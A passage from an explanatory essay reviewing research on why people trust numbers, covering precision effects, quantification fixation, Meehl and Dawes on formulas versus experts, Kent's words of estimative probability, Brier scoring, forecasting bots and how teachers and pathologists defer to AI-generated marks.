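How precisely someone states a number also affects how much people trust that person. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on this by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014). In one, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some with decimals, such as 20.85 miles, and some in whole numbers, such as 21 miles. The volunteers thought that people who gave more digits were more confident. In the other, volunteers played a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, with price suggestions from an audience, and preferred advisers who said something like $63 to those who said $60.

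Treating a precise number as a sign of knowledge is sensible if people round their numbers when they are unsure. *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) gives the example of two people asked for the height of Mount Everest, which the paper lists as 8,844.43 meters. One says 9 kilometers and the other says 8,925 meters. The second answer is closer, but it implies knowledge to the nearest meter and is wrong by about 80 meters. The first implies a height between 8.5 and 9.5 kilometers, which is correct.

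Welsh and colleagues then tested whether exact answers are more accurate. Forty people read 40 facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero, and answered questions about 20 of them from memory. A little over half of their answers ended in zero, so people did round. For the average participant, the correlation between precision and accuracy was 0.22 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so a listener would have benefited slightly from preferring exact answers.

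Seven participants never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think they filled in final digits they did not know. Seven people are too few to prove much, but their results show how precision can mislead. Extra digits are a sign of confidence only if the speaker would have rounded when unsure.

A program that calculates a score usually keeps the decimals. The arithmetic behind *G-EVAL*'s 2.59 and the cancer-care score of 35.71 would produce as many decimals for a doubtful case as for an easy one. A reader who takes them as a sign of confidence is mistaken, although precision is a weak sign of confidence when a person gives the number.

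Precision can also backfire. In *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (2016), Loschelder, Friese and colleagues compared amateurs with experts such as real estate agents. The more exact an opening price was, the more it influenced amateurs. Experts responded to moderate precision too, but an extremely exact price had less effect on them, apparently because it made the other side look less competent. The metastudy on anchoring found that an anchor's precision had little effect on how strongly it influenced people. Precision may therefore matter mostly because of what people infer about the person who gives the number, and an expert who knows how exact a figure can reasonably be will infer something different.

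Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics can impress readers. Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of the research described in two abstracts. One abstract, chosen at random, had an extra sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in context. Participants with degrees in fields such as the humanities and social sciences rated the research higher when the equation was included, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

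Ease of use cannot explain this result, because nobody could compare or calculate anything with the equation. Deference to what looks rigorous explains it better, and so does ordinary respect for skills one lacks. But a score differs from an equation because almost every reader can understand 7 out of 10, or thinks so. Training in mathematics may therefore give less protection when the number looks simple.

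### Quantification fixation

People usually use scores to compare options and choose between them. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, tested whether people decide differently when one feature of each option appears as a number and another as a picture or in words. They ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, and preregistered their predictions and planned analysis for each one before collecting the data.

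In the hotel experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had 3 stars, and Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had 5 stars. Half the participants saw the ratings as numbers (3.0 and 5.0) and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of stars. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so each symbol had an obvious value. When the ratings were numeric, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe. When the prices were numeric, 33.0% did.

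Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, which means giving a consideration more weight because it appears as a number. The same thing happened in all eight of their main experiments:

| Choice | Option | Chose it when its stronger feature was a number | Chose it when its weaker feature was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | Better in management, worse in calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
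| Conference site | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee to promote | Likelier to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker to hire for a quiz | Better at math, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, chosen in person | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Park project, easy numbers | More benefit, less efficient | 84.1% | 75.0% |
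| Charity, national sample | Better finance score, worse culture score | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Several of these experiments address the objections that stars and words are vague, that numbers seem more exact, or that participants were careless because nothing was at stake. In the conference experiment, a key on the page defined each phrase, so "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3. The intern experiment used ranges, with 93–97% in place of an A, so the numbers were no more exact than the grades. In the hiring experiment, participants had a reason to choose carefully because they earned 5 cents for each trivia question that their chosen worker had answered correctly. Math scores predicted trivia results better than angle scores did, and people who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 6% less.

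The promotion experiment is the most useful for judging model scores, because it also included groups that saw both features in the same form. When both features were numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance. When both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The share rose to 44.2% when only the chance of advancement was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the chance of staying was. Numbers therefore changed the decision mainly when one feature was a number and the other was in words.

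A selection committee might have a model's score for each applicant's written test, such as 82, and a paragraph from an interviewer about how the applicant works with others. Even if the committee considers both equally important, the results suggest that the test will count for more. This can happen even if nobody on the committee believes the model is accurate or thinks about where the score came from.

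### Importance, attention and ease

Quantification fixation could occur without any bias if people take a number as a signal of what matters. For example, they might infer from an exact price on a website that price is important. Chang and colleagues tested this explanation with a choice between two restaurants, one cheaper and one closer. In the original version, 85.4% chose the cheaper restaurant when the cost was given in dollars, and 59.4% did when the travel time was given in minutes.

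The *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* describe a test of whether numbers signal importance, in which 500 other people saw the same layout with the values missing. One group saw that the cost would appear as "$XX" and the distance as shaded footprints. The other saw that the distance would appear as "XX minutes" and the cost as shaded cash symbols. Both groups then said which of the two mattered more. If numbers signal importance, the first group should have picked cost more often, but 72.4% of them did, compared with 76.4% of the second group. A further statistical test showed that any real difference was probably under 10.5 percentage points, much less than the 26-point shift in the choices.

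This is a good test of what people say matters, but some might say that cost matters equally in both layouts and still treat the number as a cue when they choose. The test also measures importance rather than trust. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that people may find numeric information more trustworthy, or think that experts do, and leave that question to later research. Their experiments therefore do not rule out the historians' explanation.

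Other supplementary experiments ruled out simpler causes. The effect persisted when participants had to look at the options for at least ten seconds. It also persisted when they were first asked to compare the gaps between the options, even though 77.6% correctly said that the gap between the two numbers was the same size as the gap between the two bars. Participants remembered numbers slightly better than symbols (93.3% of the time versus 91.7%), but this difference didn't predict their choices.

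Chang and colleagues argue that people rely on numbers when making trade-offs because numbers are easier to compare. To test this, they asked participants to choose between two park projects, showing some people scores of 75/100 and 25/100 and others the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92, which are harder to compare. With the easy scores, presenting benefit rather than efficiency as numbers raised support for the more beneficial project from 75.0% to 84.1%. With the awkward scores, support went from 78.4% to 72.7%, so the effect disappeared. When they repeated the experiment with other scores, awkward numbers only reduced the effect, from about 34 percentage points to about 25.

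In two experiments, the researchers also asked participants how comfortable, confident and at ease they felt using each piece of information. Participants gave the numbers higher ratings, but these ratings accounted for only about 14% of the shift in choices in one experiment and 18% in the other. Participants also gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have rated whatever they had just relied on as easy to use. The awkward fractions are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random, though 51/68 may also look odd enough to make people suspicious of the score.

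The last main experiment tested who is most affected by the change of format. A nationally representative sample of 602 US adults chose a charity to receive a real dollar, then took a short test of numerical skill and answered questions about how comfortable they are with numbers, such as how good they are at working out a 15% tip. The effect was larger for people who were more comfortable with numbers, but numerical skill made no clear difference. For someone of average comfort, the change of format shifted the chance of choosing the charity with better finances by about 30 percentage points. Each extra point on the six-point comfort scale added about 10 points to that shift.

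That pattern fits the explanation based on ease of comparison. People who are comfortable with numbers subtract 85% from 96% and have an 11-point difference to act on, while people who aren't may look at the bars instead. The first group subtracts correctly but gives the result more weight than they would if they saw it as a picture, and being good at arithmetic gives them no particular reason to notice this.

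Eriksson's participants with mathematical training resisted the equation, while people comfortable with numbers were more prone to quantification fixation. Both results can be true because Eriksson tested whether people recognize nonsense, and the fixation research tested how they weigh sound information. A data analyst may see that a score's second decimal is meaningless and still give the score more weight than a written reference.

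### What a warning could change

Porter's historical cases suggest that people trust numbers because they look impersonal. If so, warning readers that a score is subjective should reduce its influence. But the warning would make little difference if ease of comparison is enough to give scores influence, since readers can agree that the scores are subjective and still find 82 and 74 easier to compare than two paragraphs.

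The conference experiment comes close to testing this. Participants knew that a committee had assessed both the connections and the sustainability of each site, so both ratings came from the same people and the same kind of judgment. They still gave more weight to the rating in numerals. A defender of the historical view could reply that digits look objective whatever their source, and that nobody told the participants to doubt the committee. In a stronger test, researchers would tell participants that the ratings were one person's rough opinion and check whether they still gave more weight to the numerical one.

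The research on anchoring suggests that such a warning would help but not solve the problem. People rely less on anchors that tell them little, so their beliefs about a number's source matter. But the lawyers had the strongest possible warning, since they rolled the dice themselves, and their sentences still followed the total. For quantification fixation, the promotion experiment suggests giving all the considerations in the same form instead. A committee could ask for the interviewer's opinion as a number too, or have the test result described in words. The model's score would then no longer gain weight just because it was the only number on the page. But it would be no more accurate, and turning the interviewer's opinion into a number would bring back the problems of commensuration.

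## The defence of numbers as judgments that can be checked

Asking an interviewer for a rating instead of a paragraph puts different qualities on one scale, but it also lets an employer find out how good the interviewer is. If a company hires 200 people whom the interviewer rated from 1 to 10, it can later compare the ratings with how those people did. If the interviewer had written 200 paragraphs, the company would first have to turn each one into something like a rating. A third explanation for trust in numbers is therefore that people may have good reason to prefer them, because a number can commit whoever gives it to something that others can check.

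### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and type of crime, and counted how many pointed toward success or failure on parole in the opinion of experts. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

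In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' judgments about people with conclusions reached by combining the facts mechanically, using a formula or table. The mechanical method did at least as well as the professionals in every study, although Meehl first scored one study for the professionals because it contained a statistical error.

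William Grove later gathered 136 studies that compared professionals' judgments with a formula's, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 and the professionals in 8. The other 64 were close, which roughly means that the gap between the two hit rates was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60%. In most studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more. Grove and Meehl count the close results in the formula's favor because formulas usually cost less. On accuracy alone those results are ties, so professionals often do as well as the formula but seldom do better.

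The formulas do not even have to be good. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared judges' predictions with those made by adding up the same information in several ways. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

| Prediction | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tried on new cases |
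|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the judges were a psychology graduate admissions committee. The equal-weight formula converted each applicant's test score, college grades and college's selectivity to a common scale and added them up. Only 23 students had usable committee ratings, so 0.19 is a rough figure, but the other rows show the same pattern. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows because weights fitted to small samples are unstable. The exception was the psychiatric diagnoses, which came from 861 patients.

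Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did. This is a reason to prefer a rubric to a single overall mark, if the criteria are the right ones.

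Part of the trouble is that judges are inconsistent. The second column of figures gives the results for a formula that researchers fitted to a judge's own decisions and used in the judge's place. The formula did better than the judge, presumably because it treated identical cases identically. But random weights with the correct signs did about as well on average, so the formula had probably not captured any special wisdom in how the judge weighed things.

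Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made inconsistency the subject of a book, *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. It adds to error in the same way as bias, the average amount by which judgments are too high or too low:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

A teacher who gives every essay 10 points too many has a bias of 10 and no noise. Another teacher's marks are right on average but scatter around the correct mark with a standard deviation of 10. Both have an average squared error of 100. A school that keeps only written comments would have trouble detecting either problem.

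None of this shows that writing a judgment as a number improves it. The Oregon committee also gave numerical ratings, and the psychologists who diagnosed neurosis or psychosis used an 11-step scale. Both groups' ratings were poor, and researchers could show this because the judges had recorded them as numbers.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, whose office had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls then asking the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20,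 so they had all approved the phrase while disagreeing about how likely an attack was.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant about 93%, give or take 6. Their first version had 11 levels, but they cut it to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls the "poets", still objected that the table gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers would take away only a general impression, however carefully an analyst chose the words.

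The confusion could have serious consequences. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. As Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, the Joint Chiefs wrote in their report that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which President Kennedy took as favorable. He approved the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed.

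Better vocabulary can reduce such misunderstandings. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood word lists based on evidence of how people use the words better than the official lists of climate scientists and intelligence agencies. But such a list works by giving each word a range of numbers, as Kent's table did.

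### Scoring a probability

Once a forecaster has stated a probability, anyone can score it when the answer is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster makes ten claims at 90% and seven prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 2.5 and the average is 0.25. At 70%, the same ten claims would have scored 0.21. Saying 50% every time, with no knowledge of the claims, would also have scored 0.25, so the forecaster's overconfidence canceled out the benefit of anything they knew.

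If the forecaster had called all ten claims "likely", nobody could compute a score without first choosing a number for the word. Ten claims called "serious possibilities", seven of which came true, would score 0.22 if the phrase meant 80% and 0.46 if it meant 20%, and a writer who has not committed to either number can pick the more flattering one afterwards.

A single event shows little about who forecasts better, even when the forecasts are numerical. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the suspected house at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Bin Laden was there, so the deputy director's estimate gets the better score, 0.16 against 0.36, but a lucky guess could have scored the same. The figures did make the disagreement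 plain before the raid, which the phrase "serious possibility" had not done in 1951.

Over many events, fairly small differences between probabilities carry information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 forecasts about world politics by 1,832 people and found that rounding the percentages to the broad categories that common phrases stand for made the forecasts less accurate. These forecasters had volunteered for a tournament and made at least 25 predictions in a year, so the last digit of a casual guesser's estimate may be less informative.

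### Testing for an illusion of rigor

Many intelligence officials avoid percentages because they fear that decision makers will mistake a guess for science. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) call this the "illusions of rigor" argument. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, they tested it on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on a larger group recruited online. In one story, militants in Syria were holding three aid workers hostage. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read 65% and 80% instead. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported a raid and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

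Numbers did not make any group more willing to act. In the main group of officials, average support across three such stories fell by 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. In a second group of 199, who read only the hostage story, support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The online participants also became more cautious. Numbers also did not make good prospects look better and bad ones look worse, as they should have if officials simply gave more weight to whatever analysts expressed in figures.

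Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution came from careful thought or from a dislike of deciding by numbers. Multiplying the probabilities may have contributed to the caution. The chance that the hostages were there and would come out alive was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

The result is evidence against the idea that a number automatically makes a guess persuasive, but it does not settle whether numbers get unearned authority. Both versions of the story stressed that the estimates were subjective. Each participant also saw all the probabilities in the same form, but Chang and colleagues found that numbers gain weight mainly when people weigh them against words. And the experiment measured support for a decision, not how far participants moved toward the analysts' opinion.

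In a second experiment, officials estimated the chances that 35 statements were true, some using percentages and others choosing from seven phrases. To compare the two groups, the researchers sorted the percentages into seven bands matching the phrases and gave each band its average value. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases. They were too certain, with estimates that were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for the other group. Other ways of converting the phrases to numbers reduced the gap in scores to between 6% and 11%.

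Most of the damage came from the weakest forecasters, and the better half of officials showed no clear difference. Training may help with such errors. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a later study of 1,894 officials. Still, asking for a number can make a judgment slightly worse while making it easier to check.

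### Forecasting bots with a record

Some models' numbers have earned authority through this kind of scoring. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests in which bots built on language models and professional human forecasters state probabilities for future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A statistical tie does not prove that the two teams were equally good, but it is much better evidence of the bots' skill than a confident-looking percentage.

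Only some bots have that standing. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Someone who trusts whichever bot is at hand because they heard that AI now forecasts as well as professionals is crediting it with other bots' results.

A score also needs a suitable comparison. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that even a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But *The copier line*, a critical analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably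 beat it. A model could therefore match superforecasters on those questions and still add nothing for someone who can look up the price.

Public records like these can change people's minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the best models are close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but anyone who doubts the new opinion can check the leaderboards that support it.

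### Scores with nothing to check against

The formulas in Meehl's studies and the bots on Metaculus predicted things that later happened or didn't. When a model gives an essay 7 out of 10 for its argument, no later event can show that it deserved an 8. In that respect the 7 is closer to "likely" than to 70%. Fowler's F has the same defect, because no event defines an F. If ChatGPT had instead put the risk of a heart attack within ten years at 5%, researchers could have checked such estimates against what happened to many patients. A number can be checked only if it refers to an outcome or an agreed standard.

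Human experts face this difficulty too. Friedman notes that the line between success and failure in national security is often subjective. The organizers of the forecasting tournament avoided the problem by asking only questions precise enough for judges to record an answer.

Dawes argues that formulas are still worth using when nobody can measure the outcome. A graduate school might want students who will have fulfilling careers, but it would have to wait at least 20 years to find out who did. It can still score applicants by adding up a few traits that probably make such a career more likely. In the 1970s, Denver officials were fighting over which bullets the police should carry. Researchers got them to name what mattered, which was stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, and the researchers weighted them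 equally because the officials could not agree on weights. The bullet with the highest total was better in all three respects than the one then in use, and the city council accepted it.

This is a good precedent for a rubric because it separated the choice of values from the technical ratings and let everyone see both. But the experts were rating physical effects that tests could measure, and no such test exists to check a model's verdict that an essay's argument is sound.

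Under Grove and Meehl's definition, any procedure that gives exactly reproducible predictions is mechanical, so a model that always returned the same score for the same essay would qualify. But reproducibility alone would not justify giving the model the same reputation as the formulas in their 136 studies. That reputation comes from comparing the formulas' predictions with known outcomes, and essay scores have usually not been tested this way.

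Even when outcomes exist, the way people use a score can hide them. An employer who rejects every applicant below 60 never learns how those applicants would have done. Dawes describes a related problem in which admissions officers feel vindicated when a student they picked does well, although much of that success may be due to the program itself. On this kind of evidence, a hiring score could look excellent for years whether or not it was accurate.

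Often nobody checks the judgments. Grove and Meehl say a clinic could test a prediction formula by having a clerk tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases, yet most professionals kept relying on judgments whose success rate they had never recorded. Kent's office knew that a figure could easily go beyond its evidence. When it had to produce tables on how a foreign power might divide a future nuclear stockpile, it printed a warning in red across them in case someone separated them from the accompanying cautions.

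People can also give a formula less authority than its record has earned. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing neurosis and psychosis because it made obvious errors, although, as far as Dawes knew, nobody had ever found a human judge who did better.

Checkability therefore justifies trust in some numbers better than it explains why people trust numbers in general. If it explained their behavior, readers would defer more to a score with a published record than to the same score without one, and less after a run of misses. They would also give more weight to an adviser who writes in prose but has a documented record than to an untested one who gives percentages. But the people choosing hotels in Chang and colleagues' experiment saw no record of past accuracy, and the number still swayed them.

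## Whether people defer to numbers more than to prose

The explanations for trust in numbers all assume that people defer more to a number than to the same judgment in words. To test this, researchers have to keep the judgment fixed and change its form, for example by telling some readers that an essay deserves 55% and others that it is rather weak. Many experiments that seem relevant change something else. Some show everyone the same 55% and vary whether a model or a teacher supposedly gave it, which measures trust in machines rather than trust in numbers. Others compare the marks people give before and after they see a model's 55%. A change in their marks is evidence that they take advice, but a paragraph from the same model might have moved them just as far.

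### Forecasts in words and in percentages

In early experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, forecasters called an event unlikely or gave it a 20% chance, and the event always happened. Participants then found the forecasters who had given a percentage more credible, but before they learned the outcome, the format made no significant difference. The number may therefore only have reduced the blame for a wrong forecast. The result from before the outcome was known is more relevant to model scores, because people usually have to act on a score before anyone knows whether it is right.

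Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how people judge forecasts after learning the outcome. In their first experiment, 258 Americans and Canadians imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a substantial rise was unlikely, was likely, had about a 20% chance, or had about a 70% chance. Participants then imagined following the forecast, by buying the stock or leaving it alone, and learned whether it had gone up or down. They rated the forecast's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into one measure of credibility. A second experiment, with 601 people, used 25% and 75% instead.

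Numbers gave the adviser no general advantage in either experiment. When the adviser gave a low chance and the stock rose, the adviser was more credible after giving a number than after saying "unlikely", by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock fell, the adviser was more credible after saying "unlikely", by 0.80 and 0.46. When the adviser gave a high chance, the format made no difference, whether the forecast was right or wrong.

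Collins and Mandel explain this by what each phrase draws attention to. "Unlikely" makes people think of the stock not rising, so it sounds like advice against buying. "A 20% chance" makes them think of a possible rise, so the recommendation is less clear. An adviser who seems to have given clear advice gets more credit if it works and more blame if it fails. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy, so the format didn't change the recommendation when the chance was high.

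Participants took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, although the researchers had paired it with 25%. This mismatch can't explain the results. When the stock rose, participants judged the adviser who said "unlikely" more harshly than the one who said 25%, even though a 48% forecast would have been less wrong.

These experiments measured an adviser's reputation after the event. Participants had no estimate of their own to revise, so the experiments could not measure how far they deferred. The results are still evidence against the idea that giving a number makes an adviser more credible, as are Friedman's experiments, in which national security officials were no more willing to approve a raid when analysts used percentages.

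### Why people paid to persuade choose words

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) found that people who want to persuade others choose words more often than numbers. We would expect the opposite if numbers were generally more persuasive. In the first study, 500 senders learned the share of red balls in a box and described it to receivers, who had to estimate it. The senders saw the share on a slider with no figure on it, so that they would not start out fixed on one format (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024, an earlier version of the paper). About half of the senders wrote a percentage, picked a word or phrase such as "almost certain" from a list of 13, and said which of the two messages they would rather send.

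These senders preferred words 14% of the time when they earned more if the receiver's estimate was accurate. That share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned more for pushing the estimate up or down. In a second study, academic researchers described the results of papers to government policymakers. The researchers preferred words 13% of the time when they were paid for accuracy, and that share was 29 percentage points higher when they were paid to make the results look large.

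Thaler and colleagues think the senders wanted to exaggerate without lying outright. A sender who knows the chance is 57% would be lying if they wrote 66%, but can call a red ball "probable" and claim to have meant 57%. In the first study, senders who were paid to persuade exaggerated by more than 3 percentage points in 26% of their percentages and in about half of their phrases. The other half of the senders had to choose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, such as 55 to 65 percent. When paid to persuade, they chose the range 30 percentage points more often, which suggests that senders preferred words because words are vague.

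Receivers' estimates were also less accurate when the message was in words. When the sender wanted an accurate estimate, receivers were wrong by an average of 2.5 points after a percentage and 8.7 after a phrase. When the sender was paid to persuade them, the errors were 12.9 and 26.1 points. In both formats, receivers' estimates stayed close to what the message seemed to mean, because they had never seen the box and had only the message to go on. Even when they knew what the sender was being paid for, they corrected for it very little. The larger errors after phrases therefore do not show that receivers trusted words more.

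In this game it made sense to trust a percentage more than a phrase, because most people were reluctant to write a false figure. That reason doesn't apply to a language model, which generates false percentages in the same way as true ones. Someone who has learned from dealing with people that exact figures are usually honest may therefore trust a model's figures too much.

### The same mark from a colleague or a machine

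The largest recent experiment on deference to AI marks, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest that an algorithmic grading system had. A list next to the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct.

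Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was wrong in both cases. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if it was labeled as a colleague's and about 1.6 if it was labeled as the AI's, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' backgrounds and where they worked, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference, but that estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. When the researchers analyzed both cases together, the label mattered significantly more for harsh marks.

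Every teacher in the experiment saw a number, so the experiment can't show whether people defer to numbers more than to words. A comment such as "average work" might have had the same influence as the 5, and the same extra influence when it came from an AI. Porter's view is that people trust numbers because numbers look impersonal, which predicts that teachers will move further toward a mark if they think a formula produced it. The experiment does test this prediction, and the results fit it for harsh marks but not for generous ones.

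Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign that a grader is competent. The evidence is weak, because teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own marks, and on average they still rated the algorithm as less competent than the colleague. Teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology seemed more inclined to leave the AI's harsh mark unchanged, though some of these differences could be due to chance. Teachers' general distrust of AI did not prevent the effect. Their average willingness to let AI grade was about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5.

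Both groups marked too low after seeing the 5, and this mattered more than the label. Accepting the 5 would have put a teacher 3 points off. Teachers who saw it as a colleague's mark were still off by almost half that much, even with the correct answers in front of them. Some of this error may have come from their own strictness, but there is no way to tell how much, because no group marked the exercise without seeing a 5 first.

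### How far experts move toward advice

The usual measure of that influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The teacher who went from 60 to 75 after seeing a model's 80 had a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the teacher adopted it. The weight is negative if the teacher moved away from the advice, and it can't be calculated if the teacher's first estimate already matched the advice.

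*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people usually moved about 30% of the way toward advice. In one study of advice from algorithms, people moved about 45% of the way, and in another, family doctors moved about 54% of the way toward an AI's assessment of cancer risk. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they are a weak basis for comparing trust in algorithms with trust in people.

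Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. On average they moved about half way toward the AI, with a score of 0.51. This score comes from a variant of the weight of advice:

distance moved / (distance moved + distance still remaining to the advice)

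The variant always gives a result between 0 and 1, but it ignores the direction of the move. Suppose an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60%, and the expert then says 30%. The ordinary weight is −0.5, because the expert moved away from the AI. The variant gives 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25, as if the expert had partly followed it. Experts who judge an image twice rarely give exactly the same answer, so some of the 0.51 may be ordinary inconsistency.

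The researchers also used a regression to estimate how much the first estimate and the AI's estimate each contributed to the final one. The weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. This method takes direction into account, but even 0.44 may be a little high. The experts looked at each image again in the second round, and the second look alone could have brought them closer to the right answer, and so to the AI's answer when it was right. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much this mattered. When the experts had only ten seconds per image, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

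Some of this influence was justified. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But a pathologist often needs to know only whether a sample has enough tumor cells for a DNA test, which for one common method means at least 25%. The advice made the experts slightly worse at that decision. They gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, while the advice corrected a wrong judgment in 29.

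If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight for the expert to give the AI's estimate is one half. A weight of about a half therefore doesn't by itself show too much trust. The result also doesn't show that the experts were persuaded by the number, because the screen included which cells the AI had detected and examples to explain its reasoning, and none of the experts got the AI's estimate in words.

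### When explanations persuade more than numbers

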